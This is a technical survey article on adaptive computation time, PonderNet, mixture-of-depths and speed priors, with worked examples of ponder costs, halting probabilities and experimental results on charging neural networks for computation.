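# Adaptive computation time, ponder penalties and mixture-of-depths: charging neural networks for computation during training

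## Charging a network for its steps, and the idea of a speed prior

Adaptive computation is a family of machine learning methods that let a neural network spend more processing on some inputs than on others. Most networks put every input, easy or hard, through the same sequence of operations, and engineers fix the length of that sequence before training. A network with adaptive computation learns when to stop early or skip operations, and its training usually penalizes or limits the computation it uses. Engineers want this because it could make models cheaper to run. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have also hoped that penalizing computation would change what kind of model training produces, by favouring quick ways of solving a task over slow ones. They call this preference a speed prior, a term from theoretical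 computer science, where it has an exact meaning.

### Fixed and variable depth

A neural network is a chain of layers, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the training loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training data. For a language model, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly, and training moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a standard set-up, the amount of computation does not affect the loss, so it has no influence on how training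 changes the parameters.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block first applies self-attention, which updates the numbers that represent each token using those of other tokens, and then a small network (the MLP) that processes each token separately. A standard transformer with 24 blocks applies all 24 to every token, whether the next token is a predictable comma or the answer to a sum. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that not every token needs that much computation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had similarly complained that the experimenter had to decide beforehand how much computation the networks of his day would give each input.

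A network that applies the same layers repeatedly can vary its depth. Graves worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state with one fixed function. He let the network apply that function several times to the same item before moving on. He noted that giving each repetition its own parameters would blur the difference between a network with more parameters and one that takes more steps. A looped transformer also reuses its layers. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the layout of Ouro, a family of looped language models released in 2025. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and it applies the whole stack up to four times, so a token can pass through 96 layers. A step is one pass through the repeated layers, or through a single block in a transformer that does not loop.

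The network needs a way to stop repeating, usually a halting unit. After each step, this small learned output gives a score or a probability for stopping there. Papers on language models call it a halting head or an exit gate.

A halting unit trained on prediction loss alone tends to use the largest number of steps available. In Ouro, the loss for a token is an average of the losses after steps one to four, weighted by the probability of stopping at each. If the prediction after step four is on average even slightly better than the one after step three, moving probability from three to four lowers the loss, which includes no penalty for the extra step. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) describes the unregularised exit gate as putting all of its probability on the last pass. Graves expected the same of recurrent networks, which without a constraint would "ponder" each input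 for as long as possible. Training on this loss shifts probability towards an earlier stop only where further steps make the prediction worse, not to save computation.

### A price, a target distribution and a quota

The most direct remedy is to put a price on steps. Graves added a time cost to the loss, so that training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \tau \times \text{ponder cost},$$

where the ponder cost of his method, adaptive computation time (ACT), is the number of steps plus a small remainder, and τ is a weight that the experimenter chooses. An invented case shows the effect, leaving the remainder aside. Let the prediction loss on some input be 0.500 after three steps, 0.470 after four and 0.465 after five. At a price of 0.01 per step the totals are 0.530, 0.510 and 0.515, so four steps are best. At 0.001 the fifth step pays for itself, and at 0.05 even the fourth does not.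 Everything hangs on τ, and Graves found the behaviour of his networks quite sensitive to it. He also saw no obvious way to choose it, short of cases where time and error have a common measure such as money. A term of this kind, which grows with the number of steps taken, is a step penalty.

A target distribution works differently. The experimenter writes down in advance how often the network ought to stop after one step, after two, and so on, and the loss penalises departures from that pattern. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

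$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_n p(n)\,\log\frac{p(n)}{q(n)},$$

which is zero when the learned distribution p equals the target q and grows as p puts weight where q has little. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, used a geometric target, in which each further step is less probable than the last by a constant factor. Take a limit of four steps and a factor of one half, which gives target probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. A network that always stops after the first step then has a divergence of 0.63, and one that always takes all four has a divergence of 2.71. Late stopping costs more, and so this target contains a step penalty.

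Some targets do not directly favour fewer steps. Ouro's training rewards the exit gate for the entropy of its stopping distribution, which measures how widely the distribution spreads. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, this reward equals, up to a constant, a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. The penalty depends on how concentrated the distribution is, regardless of which steps it favours. With four possible steps, always stopping at step one and always stopping at step four both have a divergence of log 4, about 1.39. Zhu and colleagues (2025), who introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, chose this term so that the difficulty of the input would drive the exits, without any general preference for less computation. In practice, the term still tends to shorten computation, because the gate stops at step four without it, while the uniform distribution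 has a mean of 2.5 steps.

Mixture-of-depths, a method from Raposo and colleagues, limits computation with a fixed quota instead of a penalty. A block accepts only a set number of tokens. A learned scorer called a router ranks the tokens, the block processes the highest-ranked ones, and the rest skip it unchanged. In the variant that performed best in their first trials, a restricted block processed 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence, or 12.5%. Because the designers set the total computation in advance, training doesn't have to trade accuracy against speed, and the network learns only where to use that computation. The drawback is that an easy passage and a hard one of the same length receive the same total.

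### Priors and the length of programs

Graves wrote that a network would ideally use the fewest steps that solve the problem, but that finding this number in general would amount to determining the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which no algorithm can do. As a practical substitute, he added a penalty for computation time to the loss. The comparison is loose, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and not its running time. The theory of speed priors starts from this difference, since a short program can take a long time to run.

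A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data. If several hypotheses fit the data perfectly, the prior alone decides between them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2000 report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives an example. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "even numbers", and with 250 if the rule is a certain fifth-degree polynomial. Both rules fit all four numbers, so preferring the first because it is simpler requires a measure of simplicity.

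Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it as the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, one able to imitate any other, print the data. A long string that only repeats "01" has low complexity, since a few words describe it, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a prior in the 1960s. Feed the universal computer with coin tosses in place of a program, and ask how probable it is that the output starts with the string x. A particular program p of l(p) bits comes up with probability 2 to the power −l(p), so the answer is a sum over all programs that print x:

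$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

This is the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal or simplicity prior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

The formula does not include running time, so a short program that takes longer than the age of the universe gets the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. Partly for this reason, no algorithm can compute M. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

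Leonid Levin had already proposed a measure that counts time. His cost for a program is its length plus the logarithm (to base 2) of its running time t,

$$l(p) + \log t(p,x),$$

and the Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x), is the lowest such cost among the programs that print x. A doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. A program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a cost of 30. One of 25 bits that needs only 8 steps has a cost of 28 and wins, despite being longer.

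### Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

Schmidhuber wanted a prior that relates to Levin's complexity measure roughly as Solomonoff's prior relates to Kolmogorov's. He reasoned that if a machine computes the data we observe, its resources are presumably limited. He therefore postulated that the total prior probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t.

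The definition uses a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs side by side in phases. In phase i every program of at most i bits gets 2 to the power i − l(p) instructions. In phase 10, for instance, a program of 3 bits gets 128 instructions and one of 8 bits gets 4. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and receives half the probability. The Speed Prior is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-l(p)},$$

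where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i.

How a single program's weight falls with its running time is hard to see from this. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, state the same definition and rewrite it. A program first finishes in the phase whose number is its Levin cost, rounded up, and the weight of that phase is about 2 to the power −l(p), divided by t. Later phases run the program again with ever smaller weights, which at most doubles its contribution. The inner sum multiplies by 2 to the power −l(p) once more. Up to a constant factor, then,

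$$S(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\,l(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, and each extra bit of length divides the weight by four. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an equivalent procedure that makes the factor of four easier to understand. A computer draws its program bit by bit from coin tosses and works within a time budget. Whenever the budget runs out, another toss decides whether it doubles or the run ends. Reading a new program bit also halves the budget, so each bit requires one toss to set its value and, in effect, another to restore the time budget.

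Filan and colleagues also propose a variant that follows Levin's cost directly and counts length once. The choice matters, as two invented programs that print the same string show:

| Weight given to a program | 10 bits, about a million steps (2^20) | 20 bits, 32 steps (2^5) | Heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior: 2^(−length) | 2^−10 | 2^−20 | the short one, 1,024 times |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues: 2^(−length) / time | 2^−30 | 2^−25 | the fast one, 32 times |
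| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior: 2^(−2 × length) / time | 2^−40 | 2^−45 | the short one, about 32 times |

Schmidhuber's own prior here gives more weight to the program that is some thirty thousand times slower. It favours speed, but it also penalises length heavily. Filan and colleagues identify two properties that justify calling it a speed prior. One is the postulate about strings that cannot be computed in time t. The other is that if some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) contribute a vanishing share of the prior as n increases. Their variant also has both properties, and they knew of no other distribution that does.

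Unlike M, both of these priors are computable, but they are slow to compute. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's takes exponential time in general and cannot be computed in polynomial time. They also show that a predictor based on it makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time. Schmidhuber had earlier used a method closely related to the coin-tossing recipe to search for the parameters of small neural networks, and he reports that on several toy problems the results generalised extremely well from few examples. In that search he counted the running time of the program that wrote out the parameters, not that of the network that used them.

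In alignment research, "speed prior" usually refers more loosely to any bias in training towards fast computation. Proposals differ on what to minimise. Options include the average or maximum number of steps a program takes over its inputs, the number of gates in a circuit, the circuit's depth and the size of the network. Most of these are measures of size or computation, not probability distributions. A weight of 1/t for each program could not serve as a prior by itself, because there are infinitely many programs and the weights would add up to infinity. In the exact versions, the length term keeps the sum finite. PonderNet's "prior" is a halting prior, a distribution over the number of steps, and does not rank programs.

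Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a network trained with a compute penalty, a target distribution over stopping times or a compute quota does less computation when it runs, or only assigns a high probability to stopping early while the hardware keeps computing. The second is whether any of these methods acts as a speed prior, in the exact or the loose sense, so that training finds a faster way of solving the task rather than the same way stopped earlier.

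## Adaptive computation time and the ponder cost

The number of steps a network takes is hard to optimize because it is a whole number. A slight change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally shifts it by one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adaptive computation time (ACT), which Graves designed for recurrent networks, addresses this by pairing the count with a second quantity that varies smoothly. Training lowers the second quantity, which should also reduce the count.

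### Halting scores and the weighted average

An ACT network can take several steps on one item of a sequence. The input has an extra entry that equals 1 on the first step for an item and 0 on the others, so that the network can distinguish a new item from another step on the old one. Step n produces a state $s_n$ and an output $y_n$. The halting unit then turns the state into a score between 0 and 1,

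$$h_n = \sigma(W_h s_n + b_h),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range, and training adjusts $W_h$ and $b_h$ along with the network's other parameters.

The network keeps a running total of the scores and stops at the first step N at which the total reaches 1 − ε. The remainder R is whatever the scores before the last one leave over:

$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} h_i .$$

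Graves set ε to 0.01. Without it, no item could finish in one step, because a sigmoid score never reaches 1. He also capped the number of steps, at 100 in most experiments, to guard against very long runs early in training.

The network does not simply use the output of the last step. It averages the outputs of all N steps, giving each step before the last its own score as a weight and the last step the remainder, so that the weights add up to 1:

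$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n\, y_n + R\, y_N .$$

It averages the states in the same way, and passes the result on to the next item.

If the halting scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the running total is 0.2, then 0.5, then 1.1, so the network stops after the third step and N = 3. The first two scores leave R = 0.5, so the three steps have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The third score only triggers the stop, so any value from 0.49 upwards would have given the same weights. If the steps produce outputs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and the right answer is 1, the weighted average is 0.71, which is further from the answer than the third output alone. High scores on early steps therefore reduce the weight of a good final output, and training on the prediction loss tends to lower them.

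Graves averaged the states using the weights, rather than treating the weights as probabilities and picking one step at random, because random choices make gradients noisy and each choice in a long sequence affects all the later ones. Averaging is deterministic, but it assumes that a blend of two states is itself a meaningful state. Graves argued that the internal representations of neural networks behave roughly linearly, and that training would tend to concentrate the weight on a single step anyway.

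That second expectation did not hold in a later test on image networks. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) ran networks trained with a version of ACT using a simpler exit rule, which stops at the first step with a score above 0.5 and uses only that step's output. Accuracy fell by at least 5% because the weight had stayed spread over several steps and the networks depended on the combined output.

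### The ponder cost and its jumps

In the example, the ponder cost, N + R, is 3.5. Training sums the ponder costs of all the items in a sequence, then multiplies the total by the weight τ. Since R is never more than 1, the ponder cost exceeds the number of steps by at most one. Raising the score of any step before the last reduces the remainder R, which lowers the ponder cost.

The table keeps the first score at 0.2 and the third at 0.6, and varies the second.

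| Second score | Total after two steps | N | R | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.78 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 0.79 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.80 |

The cost falls steadily as the second score rises to 0.78. At 0.79 the total reaches the threshold after two steps, so the network skips the third. The second step is now the last one, and its weight is the 0.80 left over from the first score. Although the network runs one fewer step, the cost drops only from 3.02 to 2.8. Raising the second score further doesn't change the cost.

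Graves first described the ponder cost as smooth, then corrected this in a later version of the paper after five readers, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, pointed out that it has jumps. Training ignores the jumps by treating N as a constant and lowering only R. This gives the exact gradient between jumps, where N is constant, but the cost has no gradient at the jumps themselves.

Ignoring the jumps does little harm. When a rising score removes a step, the cost always drops, by 1 minus the score of the step that is now last (0.21 in the example), so the jumps go in the same direction as the slope. A network that raises its early scores to reduce R gradually approaches the point where N also falls, even though the gradient doesn't reflect that larger saving. The prediction hardly changes at that point, since the removed step had a weight of only about 0.01. The jumps do matter to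 designers who want to build ACT into a larger probabilistic model. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov point out that the reparameterisation trick, a standard technique for training such models, requires a continuous loss.

The ponder cost is a crude measure of very short computations. A network that stops after one step has a remainder of 1, because no earlier score has used up any weight, so its ponder cost is 2. A network that takes two steps with a first score of 0.98 has a ponder cost of 2.02. Doubling the computation therefore barely raises the ponder cost if the second step has almost no weight in the average. Each step after the second adds a full unit.

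### The gradient on a halting score

The effect of the penalty on training follows from the formula for the average. Suppose the network takes N steps and the score of an earlier step n rises by a small amount δ. The weight of step n increases by δ and the remainder shrinks by δ, so the output changes by δ times the difference between $y_n$ and $y_N$. The state changes correspondingly, and the ponder cost falls by δ. For every step before the last, the gradient of the full loss is therefore

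$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\cdot(s_n - s_N) - \tau ,$$

where L is the prediction loss and $\hat{L}$ is the loss with the penalty. The first term measures how much worse the current prediction becomes when weight moves from the last step to step n. The second measures the harm to predictions on later items, which depend on the state that the network passes on. The third is the saving.

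Training therefore raises an early step's score, which moves the network towards stopping sooner, unless the last step improves the answer by more than τ. If τ is 0.01 and the improvement is 0.03 per unit of weight, the gradient is +0.02 and the early score falls. If the improvement is only 0.004, the gradient is −0.006 and the score rises. The improvement is a local estimate at the current average, not the difference between the loss after n steps and the loss after N.

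The saving is the same τ whichever earlier step receives the weight. In a run of ten steps, moving weight from the tenth to the first saves no more than moving it to the ninth. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) contrasts this with a penalty on expected steps, the average stopping step that the weights imply. Under that penalty, moving the weight to the first step would save nine times as much as moving it to the ninth. However, the model in that paper always runs every step, so its penalty measures how much the prediction relies on late steps, not how much computation the model skips. Graves also tried a penalty on expected steps, but dropped it because his networks learned to lower it without running fewer steps.

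The gradient depends only on the steps the network ran. It reflects how the early steps differ from the last one, and contains no information about whether one more would help. The last step's score has a gradient of exactly zero. The number of steps can therefore grow only indirectly. If the last step is much better than the others, training lowers the early scores until their running total no longer reaches the threshold, and the network runs another step. If a network stops after one step on every item, it has no early scores, so its halting unit receives no gradient. Only changes in the states that feed into that unit can then make the network run longer.

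### Why results depend so heavily on τ

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated two of Graves's experiments. In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once and outputs whether the count of ones is odd or even. In the addition task, it keeps a running sum of numbers with up to five digits. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

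| τ | Parity: average steps | Parity solved | Addition: average steps | Addition solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | no | 1.01 | no |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | yes | 5.08 | yes |
| 0.005 | 2.03 | yes | 6.74 | yes |
| 0.001 | 2.04 | yes | 11.91 | no |

A time penalty τ of 0.1 removes the extra steps that both tasks need. On addition, too low a penalty also fails, and the network takes nearly twelve steps per number without ever reaching the target. The range that works differs between tasks, and nobody knows it before training. It also depends on the training set-up, since Graves's networks solved addition at every τ he tried. Fojo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and did not copy his parallel training. They report only one result for each setting.

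One possible reason for this sensitivity is that the gradient compares τ with the improvement from the last step, and that improvement changes as the network learns. At the start of training, extra steps help little because the network has not yet learned to use them, so even a modest τ can exceed the improvement and push the early scores up. If the network drops to a few steps before it learns to use more, it can stay there, even though the same τ would have left a well-trained network with many steps.

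An experiment with Sudoku fits this account. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a small transformer that applies one block up to 18 times and uses Graves's ponder cost. Without a penalty, the model solved 56.9% of very hard puzzles and averaged about 17 steps. With a τ of 0.001 from the first update, it solved 3.8% and averaged 3.7 steps, though he ran this case only once. When he phased in the same τ over the first 20,000 updates, it solved 57.0% and averaged 11.4 steps, about a third fewer than without a penalty.

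According to Sapunov, the network first establishes deep processing, which the penalty then trims. His training curves only partly fit this explanation. In all the runs he plots, the step count fell to between five and seven within about ten updates. In the runs with more memory, it rose again to between ten and fifteen while the penalty was still growing. Raising the penalty gradually clearly helped in this model, but it is less certain why.

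The halting unit's starting value also matters. Graves gave it a positive bias, 1 in his experiments, to prevent very long runs at the start of training. A bias of 1 produces initial scores of about 0.73, so the network stops after two steps. Sapunov tried a bias of 0, which also gives two steps at first, and set the time penalty τ to zero. Only four of 13 runs learned the task. Three of the nine failures were models without the extra memory tokens that this design needs under any setting. The other six stayed at a few steps. With a bias of −3, which makes the first scores about 0.05 and so runs every token to the step limit, all nine runs with 8 to 32 memory tokens succeeded. Graves had expected a network without a time penalty to ponder for as long as possible, but in these experiments only networks that started with many steps, or learned to move beyond a small initial number, did so.

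Other designers have concluded that the penalty causes more problems than it solves. *LT2* (2026), a paper on looped transformers, trains with a fixed number of steps, partly because the average step count can otherwise shift suddenly during training, and because a small change in the penalty's weight can switch a model from running every token to the limit to stopping every token after one step.

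### Adaptive steps against a fixed number

Unlike an ordinary recurrent network, an ACT network can take more than one step per item and can vary the number of steps between items. Fojo and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by testing a network that repeats every item a fixed number of times and uses the last output. On parity, two repeats were enough, and the network learned the task in 22,000 updates, compared with 53,000 for the fastest ACT network. On addition, it needed three repeats, while the successful ACT network that used the fewest steps averaged five. With five repeats, it also learned addition faster than ACT, in 514,000 updates rather than 899,000. The designer still has to find the right number of repeats for each task, as with τ. But the gain on these two tasks came from the extra steps, and Fojo and colleagues detected no further benefit from varying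 their number.

Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison for images in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*. They applied ACT to ResNet-101, an image classifier made of many small units that each add a correction to their input. Each unit counts as one step. For each value of τ, they also trained an ordinary network with about as many units as the ACT model used on average. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, ACT was less accurate than the ordinary network at three of the four values of τ. At a τ of 0.001, for example, ACT classified 75.05% of the images correctly and the ordinary network 75.69%, with nearly the same number of arithmetic operations.

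Their spatial version gives each position in the image its own halting scores. A position that has stopped keeps its last values while its neighbours continue. The spatial version did better where much of the picture is background. In a test of object detection on large photographs, a model with a τ of 0.005 used 56% of the operations of ResNet-101 and scored 27.6 for precision, against 29.2 for the full network. ResNet-50, a fixed network half as deep, scored 25.6 with 47% of the operations. With a τ of 0.001, the model came within 0.2 points of the full network using 72% of its operations. The percentages count multiplications and additions, not running time.

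Image networks of this kind also have a problem specific to them, because each unit has separate parameters. If the model seldom uses the last units, they get little training and never become useful enough to offset the ponder penalty for running them. The remedy was to start from a network already trained without ACT and, as in Sapunov's later experiments, to give the halting unit a bias of −3.

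### Universal Transformers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to language models. A Universal Transformer is a looped transformer that repeats a single block. With ACT, each token has its own halting scores, running total, N and R. Self-attention makes halting more complicated than in a recurrent network, because tokens still being updated must attend to those that have stopped. The method therefore copies a halted token's state forward at each step until every token has stopped or the model reaches its step limit.

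The program in the paper's appendix differs from this description in ways that affect the amount of computation and the output. It applies the block to every token at every step, halted or not, and uses a mask to keep a halted token's output fixed. That token's working state, which the other tokens read, continues to change. The program also averages differently from Graves. At each step, it multiplies the accumulated total by one minus the new state's weight, then adds the new state multiplied by its weight. With scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the three states end up with weights of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.5 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the last step has more relative influence on the output.

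Dehghani and colleagues tested the model on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks about short stories. They trained on 1,000 or 10,000 examples per task, either on each task separately or on all 20 together. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Training data | Standard transformer | Universal Transformer, fixed steps | Universal Transformer with halting |
|---|---|---|---|
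| 10,000 examples, separate | 15.2 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 examples, together | 22.1 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 examples, separate | 21.8 | 5.31 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 examples, together | 26.8 | 8.50 | 7.78 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the standard transformer comes from the repeated block. Halting lowers the error in all four rows, but by less than one percentage point. Each figure comes from the best of ten runs with different random starting values, chosen on separate validation data. Over all ten runs, the halting model's average error in the last row was 11.2%, with a reported spread of ±6.7 points, so a difference of 0.7 points between two best runs is weak evidence that halting helps.

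On a test of subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, overall accuracy was 99.2% both with and without halting. On the hardest sentences, where five nouns that differ in number from the subject stand between it and the verb, the model scored 90.7% with halting and 89.2% without. The halting model was slightly worse on sentences with only one or two such nouns.

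The most striking result comes from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage. Its compilers selected passages in which people can guess that word from the whole text but not from the final sentence alone. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. A perplexity of 142 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 142 equally likely words.

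| Universal Transformer | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Words predicted correctly | Perplexity on unselected passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fixed steps | 319 | 17% | 131 |
| 8 fixed steps | 202 | 18% | 129 |
| 9 fixed steps | 239 | 17% | 129 |
| Halting, 8.2 steps on average | 142 | 19% | 130 |

Dehghani and colleagues added the models with eight and nine steps to test whether the halting model was better merely because it ran for more than six steps. Both used about as much computation as the halting model but did clearly worse, so the extra steps alone did not explain its advantage. They suggested that halting may act as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The penalty would limit some tokens to a few steps while allowing others more, and this restriction would help the model generalise better.

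If that is right, a step penalty can change which solution the network learns as well as save time. But the evidence is thin. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, so the large drop in perplexity came mainly from the model giving higher probability to correct words that it still did not rank first. On unselected passages there was almost no difference. The halting model also averages over its steps, while the fixed models use only the last one, so some of the effect may come from the averaging rather than the penalty. In Sapunov's Sudoku experiments, ACT without a penalty ran nearly all 18 steps, and its three runs scored between 56.5% and 57.7%, while three runs with 18 fixed steps ranged from 44.9% to 63.4%. He attributes the steadier results to the averaging, though the best fixed run beat every ACT run.

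ACT brought no such benefit in translation. The Universal Transformer without ACT scored 28.9 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), against 28.0 for a standard transformer. The paper mentions that adding halting made translation marginally worse.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, tested a Universal Transformer with a newer halting rule and a penalty on the expected number of steps, whose weight they describe as typically difficult to tune. On nested arithmetic expressions, it solved 65.8% of the test cases, while a standard transformer solved 73.0%. On a logic task, using expressions one operator longer than any in training, the Universal Transformer scored 76.7% and the standard transformer 90.9%. The two designs differ in more than halting, so these figures alone do not show that halting caused the lower scores.

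Another test isolates the effect of halting more closely. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea built a variant that makes one halting decision for the whole sequence and can temporarily leave individual tokens unchanged. It reached 83.2% on the arithmetic task and 96.4% on the logic task. When they restored separate halting for each token, the results fell to 58.9% and 80.3%. They suggest that every additional halting decision is another chance to stop a token too early. Stopping early is a serious handicap in nested expressions, because an outer operation has to wait for the inner ones, and a token that has stopped can no longer take in their results.

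## PonderNet: halting as a probability with a prior

PonderNet (Banino et al., 2021) keeps ACT's repeated step and halting unit but uses the unit's output differently. ACT treats the outputs as weights and adds them up until they reach a threshold. In PonderNet, the output after step n is the probability of stopping there, given that the network has not stopped earlier. The stopping step is therefore a random variable. Its average varies smoothly with the parameters, unlike a whole number of steps, and training can compare its distribution with a prior.

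### A probability of stopping at each step

Call the conditional probability $\lambda_n$. To stop at step n, the network must have continued at every earlier step, so the overall probability of stopping there is

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1-\lambda_j).$$

Suppose the halting unit gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in the first three steps. ACT stops after the third step and weights the three steps by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. PonderNet stops at these steps with probabilities 0.2, 0.24 and 0.336, leaving a probability of 0.224 for later steps.

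ACT's scores determine how many steps the network runs during training, because its weights cannot add up to more than 1. PonderNet's scores set no such limit, so the experimenter chooses how many steps to run. Banino and colleagues usually ran the network until the stopping probabilities added up to more than 0.95, or up to a fixed maximum number of steps. They can either add the leftover probability to the last step or rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1.

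After each step $n$, the trained network halts with probability $\lambda_n$, and when it halts, it returns only that step's prediction. The same input can therefore take three steps on one run and five on the next. ACT is deterministic and computes its weighted average the same way during training and inference.

### Average of the losses, loss of the average

PonderNet's training minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\,L_n \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

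where $L_n$ is the prediction loss after step n, q is the halting prior and β is a weight. The first term is a per-step loss, which scores each step's prediction separately and then averages the scores. ACT has a mixture loss, which averages the predictions first and scores the result.

The difference matters whenever the steps disagree. If three steps output 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the right answer is 1, the weighted average output is 0.71, with a squared error of 0.084. The weighted average of the three squared errors is 0.125. The gap of 0.041 is the variance of the outputs, so a per-step loss penalizes disagreement between steps, while a mixture loss does not.

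A mixture loss also leaves a loophole. Graves dropped a penalty on expected steps because his networks could lower it without running fewer steps, and Figurnov and colleagues explain how in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*. The network raises the stopping probabilities of early steps and lowers those of late ones, but makes the late outputs so large that they still dominate the average. For example, suppose the target is 1, the first step outputs 0 with weight 0.95, and the tenth outputs 20 with weight 0.05. The average is exactly 1, and the expected number of steps is only 1.45. Under a per-step loss, the same network has an average squared error of 19, because each output is compared with the target separately.

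The gradient changes too. Raising $\lambda_n$ moves probability from all the later steps to step n, so for the prediction part of the loss

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_n}\sum_i p_i L_i = P(\text{reaching step } n)\,\big(L_n - L_{>n}\big),$$

where $L_{>n}$ is the average loss if the network continues past step n. Training raises the stopping probability if stopping now has a lower loss than continuing. ACT's gradient compares an early step with the last step the network ran, using a local estimate of the improvement. PonderNet's compares actual losses, and includes steps beyond the one where the network would probably stop.

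Banino and colleagues call ACT's gradient biased because the penalty on computation reaches the halting unit only through the remainder. PonderNet's expected number of steps, the sum of $n\,p_n$, has no jumps, so its gradient can be computed exactly, apart from what the cut-off at N omits. PonderNet also computes the loss for every possible stopping step, which avoids the noise of REINFORCE, a method that samples one stopping step at a time and makes it more likely if the loss is low.

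The number of cases to compute grows quickly when there is more than one halting decision. Two modules in a row with up to ten steps each have 100 combinations of stopping times, and three have 1,000. ACT avoids this growth by passing a single averaged state to the next module. For models with attention, which can process inputs of varying size as a whole, Banino and colleagues suggest a single halting decision for the entire input, whereas Graves used one for each item in a sequence.

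### What the KL term charges

The halting prior is geometric. It gives step n the probability $\lambda_p(1-\lambda_p)^{n-1}$, where the experimenter chooses $\lambda_p$, and its mean is $1/\lambda_p$ steps. Banino and colleagues write that they do not regularise the network "to explicitly minimize the number of computing steps", and describe the KL term as an incentive to explore different stopping times. Inserting the geometric formula into the definition of the divergence shows that it does both. Leaving the cap on steps aside,

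$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[n]-1)\,|\ln(1-\lambda_p)|}_{\text{price of steps}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \ln\frac{1}{\lambda_p}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of steps and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution. The last term is constant, so it does not affect training. The other terms penalize each expected step after the first by a fixed amount and reward spreading the probability over many steps. All terms are in nats, as is cross-entropy when it uses the natural logarithm.

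| $\lambda_p$ | Mean of the prior, in steps | Price per step, in nats | Price after multiplying by β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.00105 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.00693 |
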